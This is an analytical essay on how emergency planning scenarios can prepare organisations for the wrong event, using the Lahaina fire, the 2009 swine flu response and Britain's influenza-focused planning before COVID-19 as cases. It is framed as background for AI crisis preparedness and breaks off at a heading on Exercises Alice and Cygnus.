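# Preparing for the wrong emergency: precedents from pandemic and nuclear planning, and what they imply for AI crisis bodies

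## How a planning scenario shapes preparedness, and how it can be wrong

Emergency preparedness is the work that governments, companies and other organisations do before a disaster so that they can cope when it comes, such as writing plans, buying equipment, training staff and passing rules. Nobody can prepare for everything in detail, so planners usually start by imagining one event, called a planning scenario, and asking what it would take to handle it. Sometimes a different event arrives, and the organisation has to meet it with whatever it built for the first one. There are several well-documented cases of this in pandemic and nuclear planning. The problem is topical again because governments have begun to prepare for emergencies caused by AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that they mostly do so in the traditional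 way, ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then preparing for the ones at the top.

### From an imagined flood to a real response

Suppose the emergency manager of a small river town plans for a scenario in which the river rises five metres after four days of rain and covers the lower streets. The planning assumptions follow from that scenario: 600 people will have to leave, the town will have twelve hours' warning, and the roads uphill will stay open. The council uses these assumptions to work out which capabilities it needs, meaning what it must be able to do in an emergency, and buys boats, pumps and camp beds for the school on the hill. It then writes procedures with triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that set off a planned action. For example, when the gauge on the bridge reads four metres, police knock on doors and send everyone uphill. Crews rehearse this same response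 every spring.

One dry August a wildfire comes over the hill instead. The river gauge reads half a metre, so nobody gets the order to start knocking on doors. Residents have one hour of warning, and those who remember the drill head for the school, towards the fire. But the radios work, the crews know each other, and somebody has a list of the residents who can't walk. Radios and working relationships tend to carry over from one emergency to another better than triggers and drills, which are tied to a particular cause.

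Governments work in much the same order in practice. Under Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, officials write scenarios, estimate their probability and consequences, and then use the results to decide which capabilities to build.

On 8 August 2023, a wind-driven fire destroyed much of Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, and killed 102 people, by the count in ABC News' *Report finds 'no evidence' Hawaii officials prepared for devastating wildfire*. The county did not sound the town's four outdoor sirens, although it called them an "all-hazard" system. Herman Andaya, who headed the county's emergency agency, explained that in practice the agency used them mainly for tsunamis, according to Civil Beat's *Maui Emergency Chief Defends Decision Not To Activate Warning Sirens* (2023). The Los Angeles Times' *Maui fire exposes island's shocking lack of preparation* (2023)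 reports his fear that residents, who had learned to associate the siren with tsunamis, might have gone uphill into the fire. Andaya was defending a decision that had enraged survivors, and it is fair to doubt that silence was the better choice. But if his fear was justified, years of tsunami planning had made a working "all-hazard" system dangerous to use in a fire.

### How one event comes to stand for many

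A national government has to choose among dozens of scenarios, and many governments do so with a risk register, a list of possible emergencies that officials score for likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, is a useful example because much of its method is public. It covers 95 risks. An accompanying booklet, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explains the scales. Likelihood has five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. Officials judge the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, and of malicious acts over the next two, because attackers change faster. Impact has five grades, from minor to catastrophic, and covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services.

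Suppose the river town used those bands. A flood with a 2% chance each year has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of happening within five years, which puts it in band 4. A wildfire with a 0.1% chance each year has about a 0.5% chance over the same period, which puts it in band 2. Say the flood would ruin 50 houses (impact 3) and the fire 2,000 (impact 5). If officials multiply the two scores, a common shortcut, they get 12 for the flood and 10 for the fire, so the flood ranks first. Multiplying the underlying figures reverses the order, with an expected loss over five years of about 5 houses from flood and 10 from fire. A British-style grid avoids the multiplication, but somebody still has to decide where the bands lie. The 0.1% is also a guess, and for an event the town has never had, it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

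A risk's ranking affects how departments plan for it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released the Cabinet Office's instructions for the 2019 edition of the classified assessment. Under them, risks in the red part of the grid were likely to need their own plans. Departments could plan generically for risks with limited or moderate impact, around consequences that many emergencies share. Severe but less likely risks were judged case by case. Officials could leave a risk out of the assessment if its chance was below 1 in 100,000, or if its impact looked much like that of a more likely risk.

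Each risk that stayed on the list got one reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the risk that UK planners use as a benchmark. The Cabinet Office sensibly wanted one per risk, because it could not rank risks meaningfully if one department submitted its worst case and another its average case. Officials also wanted scenarios that could each represent a range of similar events, to keep the list short enough to use.

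Problems arise when people prepare for a scenario that was meant for comparing risks. British officials have long known this. In an official review in 2010, Deirdre Hine recorded the worry that people would read the scenario as a prediction. Hallett (2024) cites her review in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the Covid-19 inquiry. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) still states that such a scenario is not a forecast of what is most likely. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which reviewed the 2019 method, recommended that risk assessors consider several scenarios and give likelihood less weight, and Hallett came to the same view.

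### Five ways to miss

A scenario fixes several things at once, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right.

| What the planners fixed | What the river town expects | What it gets | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A flood that drives out half the town | A flood that wets a few cellars | Swine flu, 2009 |
| Type of threat | A flood | A wildfire | COVID-19, 2020 |
| Actor | Strangers sabotaging the floodgate | The contractor who maintains it | The A.Q. Khan nuclear smuggling network |
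| Size of the event | Five metres of water against a six-metre wall | Seven metres | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
| Kind of error | A flood without a warning | Warning after warning without a flood | False alarms in nuclear warning systems |

Misjudging an emergency's severity has different consequences from misjudging its size, though the two errors seem similar. An organisation that has misjudged severity can in principle scale its response up or down once it sees what it is dealing with. Misjudging size matters when protection depends on a concrete or steel structure with a fixed limit, because the structure protects completely below that limit but may give no protection slightly above it.

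A planning scenario can identify the right hazard but the wrong type of accident. Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American reactor rules centred on a large pipe suddenly breaking. This was the design-basis accident, the one a plant must be built to withstand. The operators at Three Mile Island instead faced a small leak.

A warning system can make two kinds of error, missing a real event or raising a false alarm, and making one rarer usually makes the other more common. Let *L* be the harm from a flood that catches people at home, *C* the harm from a needless evacuation, and *p* the chance of a flood tonight. Ignoring the harm from an evacuation that turns out to be necessary, evacuating is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a missed flood is 99 times as bad as a needless night in the school, the town should evacuate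 at a 1% chance, and at that threshold it should expect about 99 false alarms for every flood. Planners who have imagined only the missed flood will treat *C* as close to zero, forgetting that people stop leaving after repeated false alarms. Maui may have had a mild form of this problem. Forecasters issue a "Red Flag" warning when weather favours fire, but the Fire Safety Research Institute, which investigated the disaster for Hawaii's attorney general, reported in its *Full List of Findings and Recommendations* (2024) that conditions meeting the Hawaiian criteria differed little from a typical summer day. The institute thought this might help explain the emergency manager's response to the forecast.

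### Why organisations settle on one scenario

The last disaster is the easiest one to imagine and the easiest to get money for. In the years after the September 2001 attacks, the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios, from which officials derived a list of capabilities for the whole country. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues note that this skewed the list towards terrorist threats. A recent disaster doesn't always shape plans, however. Lahaina had already had a serious fire in 2018, but FSRI found that the fire and police departments never began a formal review of it and the emergency agency never finished one. There was therefore no regular way for the lessons of that fire to get into anyone's plan.

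Preparedness also depends on who owns each risk. In Britain, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, a single department or other public body owns each risk and also scores it. This makes it clear who has to act, but it also means that specialists in one hazard define the scenario, and that a hazard that falls between two departments may have no one to argue for it. Before the 2023 fires, Hawaii had no state body with sole responsibility for wildfire readiness. A non-profit group wrote most of the local protection plans, without state funding, while government money went mainly to firefighting.

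Planning for more scenarios also takes staff time. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Covid-19 inquiry that the unit did not realistically have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Hallett was unimpressed, but Hammond had a serious argument. No government can plan for every event, and the British system relied on identifying capabilities from a good assessment and adapting them quickly. On that view, one scenario is enough if the capabilities it produces are flexible. An organisation can find out whether they are only by trying them on a different event, and exercises seldom provide one. Exercise designers usually start from the existing plan, since their job is to find out whether staff can carry it out. The river town's crews get better at floods every spring, and ten good exercises give the council strong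 evidence that it can handle a flood, but no evidence about whether it can handle a fire.

### Plans that mainly reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that some plans are written mainly to persuade the public and regulators that a dangerous activity is under control, rather than to be used. Clarke called them "fantasy documents". The idea came from a visit to Alaska after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. In the public library at Valdez, where the Alaskan oil pipeline ends, Clarke found that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

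*Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay from the time of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, describes the figures in one of the oil industry's spill plans. The plan assumed that of every 4,000 barrels spilled, 400 would evaporate or weather away, 1,000 would disperse, skimmers would collect 1,000, and 1,600 would come ashore, where crews would recover 1,500. Clarke would have counted 20% recovery as a success, and wrote that no response on open water had ever achieved it. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where clean-up can work, and applied them almost unchanged to a huge one. Clarke reported from interviews in Alaska that summer that when the real spill came, some of the aircraft and dispersants were in places such as Arizona.

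The core of the mechanism is that planners borrow from a familiar emergency. Electric utilities know storms well, so they model the plan for a reactor meltdown on the plan for a storm, and an uncertainty that nobody can measure begins to look like an ordinary risk. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, thought this its most important contribution, but criticised Clarke for wavering between saying that fantasy documents change nothing in an organisation's daily work and saying that they do harm by making people less watchful. Guillén suspected harm but wanted better support for it. The book also includes disasters that realistic plans made less severe, so Clarke does not treat planning as useless. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends the idea to the reports that follow a disaster and argues that many of them exist to prove that somebody has done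 something.

A fantasy document fails for a different reason than a plan based on the wrong scenario. The Alaskan planners had imagined the right event, a large spill from a tanker, but they had no ability to deal with it, and a better scenario would not have given them one.

### Telling a wrong scenario from other failures

After a disaster, nearly everyone has a reason to blame the planning scenario. Ministers, for example, look less culpable if nobody could have imagined the event than if they cut the budget. Three questions help to tell these explanations apart.

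- Did the plan centre on one scenario? Budgets, triggers and exercises are better evidence here than the wording of the plan, as Maui's "all-hazard" sirens show.
- Had someone foreseen the event that came? Several British departments and witnesses described COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable contemplation. Hallett rejected this because recent outbreaks had made it foreseeable. Where nobody could have known, the planners were unlucky, and there is less to learn.
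- Does the failure trace to the scenario, and not to money, politics or poor execution? One way to decide is to hold the budget, the staff and their competence constant, change only the event they had imagined, and ask whether the response would have gone better.

The Lahaina fire only partly fits the pattern of planning for the wrong emergency. The sirens fit, since teaching residents that a siren could also mean fire would have cost very little. Most of the other failures do not. Plans from 2014 onwards had named wildfire as a danger to Maui and listed evacuation routes, vegetation and power lines as priorities, but the work was never funded, and FSRI (2024) called limited resources a principal contributor to the problems before and during the fire. Forecasters also gave accurate warnings days ahead, but ABC News reported that investigators found "no evidence" that officials had acted on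 them. The hydrants are a less clear case. The water system apparently met the state's design standards, but it lost pressure when pipes broke open in the burning houses. FSRI judged it impractical to build a drinking-water system large enough for such a fire and recommended other sources, such as pumping from pools and the sea. Planners might have arranged these sources if they had imagined the whole town burning.

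Budgets depend partly on which emergencies people imagine, so a lack of money can't be fully separated from a wrong scenario. FSRI thought that officials and the public had underrated the danger of wildfire, and that this seemed to have contributed to the underinvestment. The scenario may be the underlying cause when a government funds preparation for one hazard and neglects another, but not when it underfunds preparation for all of them.

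Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, mostly distorts judgments about whether the event was foreseen. Clarke's essay on the Gulf spill notes that one could make a long list of signs that terrorists might fly airliners into the World Trade Center. This is a weak example, because people can make that list only now that they know which signs to pick out of the thousands that pointed elsewhere. The essay's case against the oil industry is much stronger, because in 1979 a well in the same gulf had blown out, the device meant to seal it had failed, and oil had flowed for nearly ten months. When a national register lists 95 risks, someone will have foreseen almost any emergency, so a warning should count for more if it was specific, reached somebody with the power to act, and did not arrive alongside a hundred equally urgent warnings about other things.

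Selection bias is harder to correct. Inquiries follow disasters, so the record consists largely of plans that failed. FSRI acknowledges that Hawaii's counties had mostly managed their wildfires before 2023 with the same thin resources. Had August 2023 been less windy, there would have been no investigation. Suppose 100 towns each plan for a single event, and five meet a different one and suffer badly. The five case studies will be accurate, but they won't show whether 100 towns that had spread the same money over many events would have done better or worse. Such cases can show that a wrong scenario does damage, and how. Working out how often it does, or whether broader planning is worth the cost, would also require data on the other 95 towns.

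## Wrong severity: the 2009 swine flu response

The 2009 influenza pandemic led to several inquiries, which is rare for an emergency that turned out milder than expected. The virus, a new H1N1 strain known as swine flu, spread to more than 200 countries and territories but killed far fewer people than governments had prepared for. Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, reviewed the British response at the request of the UK's four health ministers. The World Health Organization (WHO) published *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), in which a committee of outside experts led by Harvey Fineberg assessed WHO's performance.

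### Planning for bird flu

For most of the 2000s, pandemic planners were thinking about bird flu. The H5N1 strain infected people in Hong Kong in 1997 and returned in late 2003. It killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, though it seldom passed from birds to people and even less often between people. Planners feared that it would start to spread easily and stay deadly, causing a pandemic like that of 1918–19, which killed at least 20 million people. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been far milder, killing fewer than 0.2% of patients, compared with 2–3% in 1918–19. It was reasonable to prepare for the worse kind, but in Hine's account, British planners gave too little thought to the milder one.

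In the reasonable worst case of the UK's main plan, the National Framework of 2007, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of the sick would die. In a country of 60 million, that is 750,000 deaths. The plan's lowest figure was 55,500. The framework listed South East Asia, the Middle East and Africa as the most likely places for the virus to emerge, and estimated that it would take two to four weeks to reach Britain. The government's first National Risk Register, published in 2008, ranked pandemic influenza as the top risk.

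The government bought enough antiviral drugs to treat half the population. Vaccine was harder, because manufacturers need four to six months to make one and can't start until they have the actual virus. In July 2007 the government signed advance-purchase agreements with two companies, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter, which in effect reserved it a place in the queue. Britain could order between 30 million and 132 million doses, the larger number being enough to give everyone two. Neither agreement had a break clause, which would have let the government cancel later deliveries.

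WHO's declaration of a pandemic would activate these agreements. WHO had a scale of six alert phases. In the version it published in April 2009, Phase 4 meant that a new virus was spreading between people well enough to cause outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 meant outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region, and Phase 6, a pandemic, meant that the virus had also taken hold in a second region. None of these definitions included how many patients died. Governments nevertheless used the phases to trigger expensive or disruptive actions, which would have made sense if every pandemic were severe. The British Foreign Office, for example, planned to change its travel advice automatically when the phase changed.

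Phase 4 was also meant to trigger "rapid containment", an attempt to stamp out a new virus where it first appeared, with mass use of antivirals, quarantine and limits on movement. Two modelling studies in 2005 suggested that this might work if it began within about three weeks, and WHO had a stockpile of three million courses of the antiviral oseltamivir for this. The idea suited H5N1, which spread poorly between people.

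### From La Gloria to Phase 6

The swine flu virus appeared in North America and was already spreading well by the time anyone noticed it. By 6 April 2009, health officials had counted 444 cases of flu-like illness in La Gloria, a Mexican pig-farming community of about 2,600 people. Two children in southern California had meanwhile caught an influenza that their doctors could not identify, and both recovered. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States established that the Mexican and Californian viruses were the same.

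WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April and moved to Phase 4, the phase meant for containment, on 27 April. By then Canada, Spain and the UK had confirmed cases, and WHO ruled out containment that same day because its advisers had concluded that it was no longer possible. WHO moved to Phase 5 two days later.

Britain did not get the weeks of warning it had expected, because its first two patients, a couple back from Mexico, tested positive on the day the WHO declared Phase 4. Ministers had to act on information that was alarming but poor. Mexico had reported 149 deaths among 878 cases, or 17%, although laboratories had linked only 18 of those deaths to the new virus. Doctors also notice the sickest patients first, and if 99 mild cases had gone uncounted for every case reported, the true death rate would have been 0.17%. Nobody knew the real number of infections, and without a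 better estimate of it the modellers advising the government could not say much about severity.

On 29 April the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that the antiviral stockpile would grow from 33.5 million to 50 million courses, enough for 80% of the population. Health staff tested suspected cases, traced their contacts and gave the contacts antivirals. They met flights from Mexico until the third week of May. Schools with a confirmed case generally closed for a week. Officials called these measures "containment", although they only hoped to slow the virus and learn more about it.

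Ministers agreed on 6 May to stop containment when the virus was clearly spreading in the community, when scientists had robust evidence that it was no worse than seasonal flu, or when the health service could not cope. These triggers suited the situation better than WHO's phases, but officials had not clearly defined the first, "sustained community transmission", and overstretched staff had to collect the evidence for it. By 19 May the Health Protection Agency wanted to stop giving antivirals to whole schools, because many children were reporting side effects or not finishing the course. Ministers agreed to this only on 10 June, and contact tracing went on until 2 July. Several people told Hine that containment could last so long only because the virus was mild, and that a severe one would have overwhelmed the staff much sooner.

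The Foreign Office did adjust its plans, dropping its automatic travel warnings as soon as it saw that they would be disproportionate. Britain also kept its borders open and allowed mass gatherings, as the framework had recommended. Still, Hine heard that the response had at times seemed designed to fit the plan rather than the virus.

WHO declared Phase 6 on 11 June and described the pandemic as moderate. The first British patient died four days later. In late July, England opened a telephone and online service that let people get antivirals without seeing a doctor. By 21 August, the British death toll was 60. People had collected more than 1.1 million courses of antivirals through the service by the time it closed the following February.

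### Ordering vaccine for everyone

The vaccine order is the clearest example of assumptions about H5N1 carrying over. On 11 May, ministers decided to buy enough vaccine for 45% of the population without waiting for Phase 6. The Department of Health soon announced agreements for up to 90 million doses, but it was still negotiating when WHO declared the pandemic and never bought any of this early vaccine. On 17 June, ministers confirmed that they wanted enough for everyone, and on 26 June the government signed contracts for 132 million doses.

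The scientific advice on how many people to cover dated from October 2007 and concerned a stockpile of H5N1 vaccine. Neither the government's emergency science group, SAGE, nor its vaccination committee explicitly reconsidered the question once there was evidence about H1N1. Hine heard that a new discussion would probably have produced the same answer, given how uncertain everyone was. Ministers also made their first decision before officials had set out all the options. Several ministers told Hine that covering everybody was the only choice they had felt comfortable with.

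Baxter accepted a break clause when the government amended its contract in 2009, but GSK refused. In late July, with vaccine yields running low, Britain bought another 30 million doses from GSK as a precaution, which brought the GSK order to 90 million. In October, trials showed that one dose of the GSK vaccine was enough for most people over the age of ten, which roughly halved the amount needed. Vaccination started on 21 October, and by 30 November the government's modellers agreed that the pandemic had peaked.

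The government used its break clause with Baxter in December 2009. It had to negotiate with GSK, and in April 2010 the two sides settled on just under 35 million doses, which was still far too many. The first priority groups contained 13 million people, and officials hoped 75% of them would accept vaccination. At one dose each, they would need about 10 million doses. Even with the children under five whom ministers included later, more than 20 million doses would have been left over.

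A different planning scenario might have prevented some of this. Officials who had also rehearsed a mild pandemic would have had a reason in 2007 to insist on a break clause or on ordering in stages. But only two companies had met the government's conditions, and GSK might have refused those terms anyway. The discovery that one dose was enough had little to do with severity, and would have left a surplus in a worse pandemic too.

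### A worst case that people took for a forecast

During 2009 the government published new planning figures three times. Hine gives the successive worst cases:

| Date | Share of population falling ill | Share of the sick who die | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Framework, 2007 | 50% | 2.5% | 750,000 |
| 16 July 2009 | 30% | 0.35% | 65,000 |
| 3 September 2009 | 30% | 0.1% | 19,000 |
| 22 October 2009 | 12% | not stated | 1,000 more |
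| Recorded by 18 March 2010 | | | 457 in total |

The July figure of 65,000 deaths did the most damage. England's chief medical officer took care to explain that it was a number to plan against, and some journalists reported it that way, but the impression spread that the government was predicting that many deaths. When the figure fell to 19,000 seven weeks later, the government seemed to have been wrong.

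The way the scientists built the scenario was also a problem, because they combined a pessimistic value for each quantity. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the share falling ill is as high as assumed, and an independent one-in-ten chance that the death rate is, the chance of both is one in a hundred. Each further pessimistic assumption makes the combination less likely still. Many of the people Hine interviewed disliked the phrase "reasonable worst case" because it made a remote possibility sound fairly likely. Hine recommended a working group on how to calculate such scenarios and use them in public.

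By the end of the first wave, the modellers had enough data to forecast the second one very accurately. The government never used those forecasts publicly because it was still focused on the planning figures, so the public heard about the unlikely outcome rather than the expected one. Hine wanted SAGE to publish its forecasts regularly in future, so that no single number would attract so much attention.

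### The dispute over the word "pandemic"

Once it was clear that most patients recovered easily, critics accused WHO of having exaggerated the danger. Some also suggested that it had rushed to declare Phase 6 to enrich vaccine manufacturers, whose contracts depended on the declaration. Their suspicions grew when they noticed that WHO had altered some of its online documents without notice or explanation, including a page that had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". To critics, WHO seemed to have changed its definition of a pandemic so that a mild virus would qualify.

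WHO replied that its official definition had always depended on spread alone. Keiji Fukuda, who led its swine flu response, had told reporters on 9 June 2009, before the declaration, that Phase 6 "does not mean that the severity of the situation has increased".

WHO's review committee largely accepted this reply but blamed the organisation for much of the confusion. It concluded that WHO had been trying to make its descriptions consistent, but had invited suspicion by changing them without announcing it. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010, when it disclosed that five members of the group and one adviser to it had declared potential conflicts of interest. The review committee found no evidence that companies had influenced any decision, and pointed out that WHO had delayed Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. Its findings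 call for some caution because WHO convened it, but its members had full access to internal documents and heard witnesses in public.

The timing of Phase 6 is strong evidence against the accusation that WHO rushed. But the critics had noticed a real flaw in the system. Governments had made Phase 6 a trigger for very large purchases. If it had been only a technical label, few people would have cared how WHO defined it.

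Adding severity to the definition would not have been easy. WHO's consultants had discussed a severity index in 2008, and the United States already had one, with five grades based mainly on the share of patients who die. WHO decided against a fixed index because the same virus would cause different amounts of harm in different countries, and early data would be unreliable. It chose a looser judgement of mild, moderate or severe, separate from the phases. The review committee thought the definition should still depend on spread, but wanted WHO to measure severity separately and practise doing so on every seasonal epidemic.

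### Whether the response was proportionate

Hine judged the British response "proportionate and effective". The main argument for this view is that ministers had to order vaccine in June, when nobody could rule out a severe pandemic. WHO's committee made the same point about governments generally. In one study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. As late as August, a panel of American presidential advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, about five times the number later estimated. The virus could also have mutated or become resistant to antivirals.

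The 2009 pandemic was also mild only on average. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65, and the risk of death compared with a typical flu season was seven times higher for children and twelve times higher for working-age adults.

Defenders of the spending compare it to insurance. Britain is usually said to have spent about £1.2 billion in total, including roughly £655 million on preparations before the outbreak. The government's economists valued a life saved at £1.6 million, so £1.2 billion is worth spending if it saves 750 lives. If the preparations could prevent one death in ten in a pandemic that would otherwise kill 750,000 people, they would save 75,000 lives, worth £120 billion. The spending would then pay for itself if the chance of such a pandemic were 1%. Nobody can say whether the programme saved as many as 750 people in 2009.

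This is a good argument for buying the drugs and reserving the vaccine, but a weaker one for signing contracts that the government could not cancel if the pandemic proved mild, or for continuing contact tracing after experts had begun to doubt its value. Hine thought ministers should decide openly, early in a pandemic, whether to prepare for the worst until evidence showed otherwise, accepting the cost and the diversion of staff, or to act on the most likely outcome and accept the risk of being unprepared for a worse one. In 2009 they mostly took the first approach without deliberately choosing it.

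The flu preparations did help. Ministers had already thought through border closures and mass gatherings, and the officials who had to work together knew each other from exercises. For the first time in any pandemic, Britain had a vaccine specific to the virus while it was still circulating. WHO could send oseltamivir to 72 countries because it already had a stockpile. Most of these capabilities would have been useful at almost any level of severity.

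However, Britain was not ready for the severe pandemic in its plans. In May 2009 the Home Office checked whether local services in England and Wales could deal with the bodies. It found that they were making progress towards coping with a national total of 55,000 deaths, though some areas still had problems. There were gaps in capacity at 210,000 to 315,000 deaths, and larger ones towards 750,000. Hine objected to a framework that implied readiness for many more deaths than anyone could handle. The figure of 750,000 resembled the oil-spill plans that Lee Clarke criticised, because it set an ambition for which nobody had provided the mortuaries and burial space.

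### What governments learned from a mild pandemic

The official lessons were mostly about flexibility. Hine recommended vaccine contracts with adjustable quantities, triggers based on evidence about the virus instead of WHO's phases, and more freedom for regions to respond differently, since some British cities had been overwhelmed while other areas saw hardly any cases. She also recommended studying ways to measure severity early, such as testing blood samples from the general population for signs of past infection. Those tests would have supplied the missing count of mild cases. WHO's committee suggested cutting the phases to three and basing the response more on assessed risk.

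Both reviews also warned against complacency. Hine still thought substantial preparation was justified, and Fineberg's committee concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic. But a government ridiculed for buying too much may well buy less next time, whatever its reviewers recommend.

France's mask stockpile is the usual example. The state held well over a billion masks around 2009, but by early 2020 it had little more than 100 million surgical masks and almost none of the high-filtration type. Politicians had attacked the government for overspending on swine flu vaccine, which plausibly made large stockpiles harder to defend. But the timing fits this explanation only loosely. In 2013 France made employers responsible for protecting their own workers, and the state then let its high-filtration masks expire without replacing them. Much of the surgical stock lasted until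 2018, when tests showed that old masks were unfit for use. Poor stock management may explain as much of the decline as the memory of 2009.

Britain kept planning for severe scenarios. It set up a reserve of 15 million vaccine doses, and the government told local planners to be ready for 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths by the end of 2010. Hine also asked the vaccination committee to advise on a range of scenarios, from less severe viruses to severe ones. All of these scenarios were still about influenza, as was the pandemic strategy that Britain adopted in 2011 and still had when COVID-19 arrived.

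## Wrong disease: influenza plans and COVID-19

When Matt Hancock became Britain's health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk. They put the chance at 3% in any year, because there had been three such pandemics in the 20th century. Their reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Eighteen months later, a coronavirus caused a pandemic. By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths linked to COVID-19. Hallett concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

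### A very large scenario and a very small one

Before 2020, Britain's classified risk assessments had two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in people. One was pandemic influenza. The other was an "emerging infectious disease", which meant a new infection other than influenza. Hallett gives the figures from three editions, in which "casualties" are people who suffer harm but survive:

| Edition | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
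|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population as casualties | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, 30 million casualties | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million casualties | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |

In the 2019 edition, the influenza scenario had about 4,100 times as many deaths as the scenario for the other disease. COVID-19 caused more than 1,000 times as many deaths as the smaller scenario, and a little over a quarter as many as the influenza scenario.

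The small scenario came from SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. SARS was very dangerous, but few people carried it without symptoms, so health workers could stop it by finding and isolating the sick. COVID-19 killed only about 1% of the people it infected, but many infected people never felt ill. In 2013 the health department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had said another new infection of this kind was likely, and warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department still took its numbers from SARS. Hallett called this a significant error, because anyone who relied on the assessment would conclude that an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza would stay small.

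Officials had also built the two scenarios on opposite assumptions. They left countermeasures out of the influenza figures because they said nobody could predict how well these would work. In the 2019 figures for an emerging disease, however, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring it under control. Comparing the 820,000 influenza deaths with the 200 from an emerging disease therefore meant comparing an unchecked outbreak with a contained one. Some of the gap reflected a real difference between the diseases, but the figures didn't show how much.

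Officials expected the influenza scenario to represent every kind of pandemic. Between 2008 and 2019, they repeatedly stated that the health department also had a national contingency plan for SARS, to cover smaller outbreaks. Hallett asked the government for this plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. The inquiry obtained only two interim plans, which public health agencies had written for their own part in a response. One, from 2003, covered SARS. The other, from 2014, covered Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of patients. These plans were meant for smaller outbreaks and the influenza plan for a different disease, so none of them suited a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza.

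### How assumptions about influenza became gaps

The government wrote its influenza plan, the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of 2011, after the mild pandemic of 2009. The plan was sensible on paper in that its aims included protecting society and the economy as well as health, and it stated that planners could adapt it to other infections such as SARS. Officials' slogan for this was "ready for flu, ready for anything".

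But the strategy assumed that Britain could not stop a new virus. Planners thought it almost certainly impossible to contain one abroad or on arrival, and did not expect local measures even to delay its spread. They had some reason to think so, since swine flu had reached Britain before anyone could try to contain it. They therefore planned to cope with the deaths. Applied to the UK's 2020 population, their assumptions implied as many as 837,500 deaths. Local services had a lower target, which was to be able to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, with perhaps half of them in the worst three. Hallett points out that people who described Britain as well prepared meant that it should have been able to manage deaths on this scale.

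Planners who expect a virus to infect half the country whatever they do have little reason to build a large system for testing people and tracing their contacts. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told Hallett that mass testing and tracing had never been the agency's plan. The agency would develop a test and pass it to laboratories, mostly in the National Health Service (NHS), and it took a "large scale" outbreak to mean a few hundred cases. The NHS in England had commissioned four new two-bed treatment centres for the most dangerous airborne diseases.

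Capabilities of that size run out fast. In one government exercise, 50 patients had about 650 possible contacts, or 13 each. At that rate, 1,000 new cases a day would mean tracing 13,000 people a day. If cases double every four days, 100 cases become 12,800 in four weeks. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, which summarises the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), Britain had a reliable test in January 2020, but a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity had temporarily halted widespread community testing by March. Policymakers then had little data on how fast the virus was spreading.

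Nobody had assessed lockdowns either. Under the 2011 strategy, the government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives, rely on voluntary compliance with its advice, and use legal compulsion only in extreme circumstances. So no department had worked out how a stay-at-home order would affect schools, businesses or vulnerable people. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told Hallett that the Treasury had never planned for a lockdown and that, as far as he knew, no other Western finance ministry had. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, argued that the department did not have enough staff to write detailed plans for every contingency. That is true, but Hallett was asking only for a list of the main economic options for different kinds of pandemic. In April 2022 the government's pandemic board observed that there was still no full risk assessment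 of measures such as lockdown, although lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

When COVID-19 arrived, ministers virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy. On 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, described lockdown to Hallett as "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time", with no guidelines on when to use it and no clear idea of what it would achieve. Hancock said he had dropped the strategy because it was "woefully inadequate". Since ministers never really tried the strategy, the response to COVID-19 is not direct evidence of how it would have performed, even against influenza. Better evidence comes from the exercises the government had already held.

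### What Exercises Alice and Cygnus found

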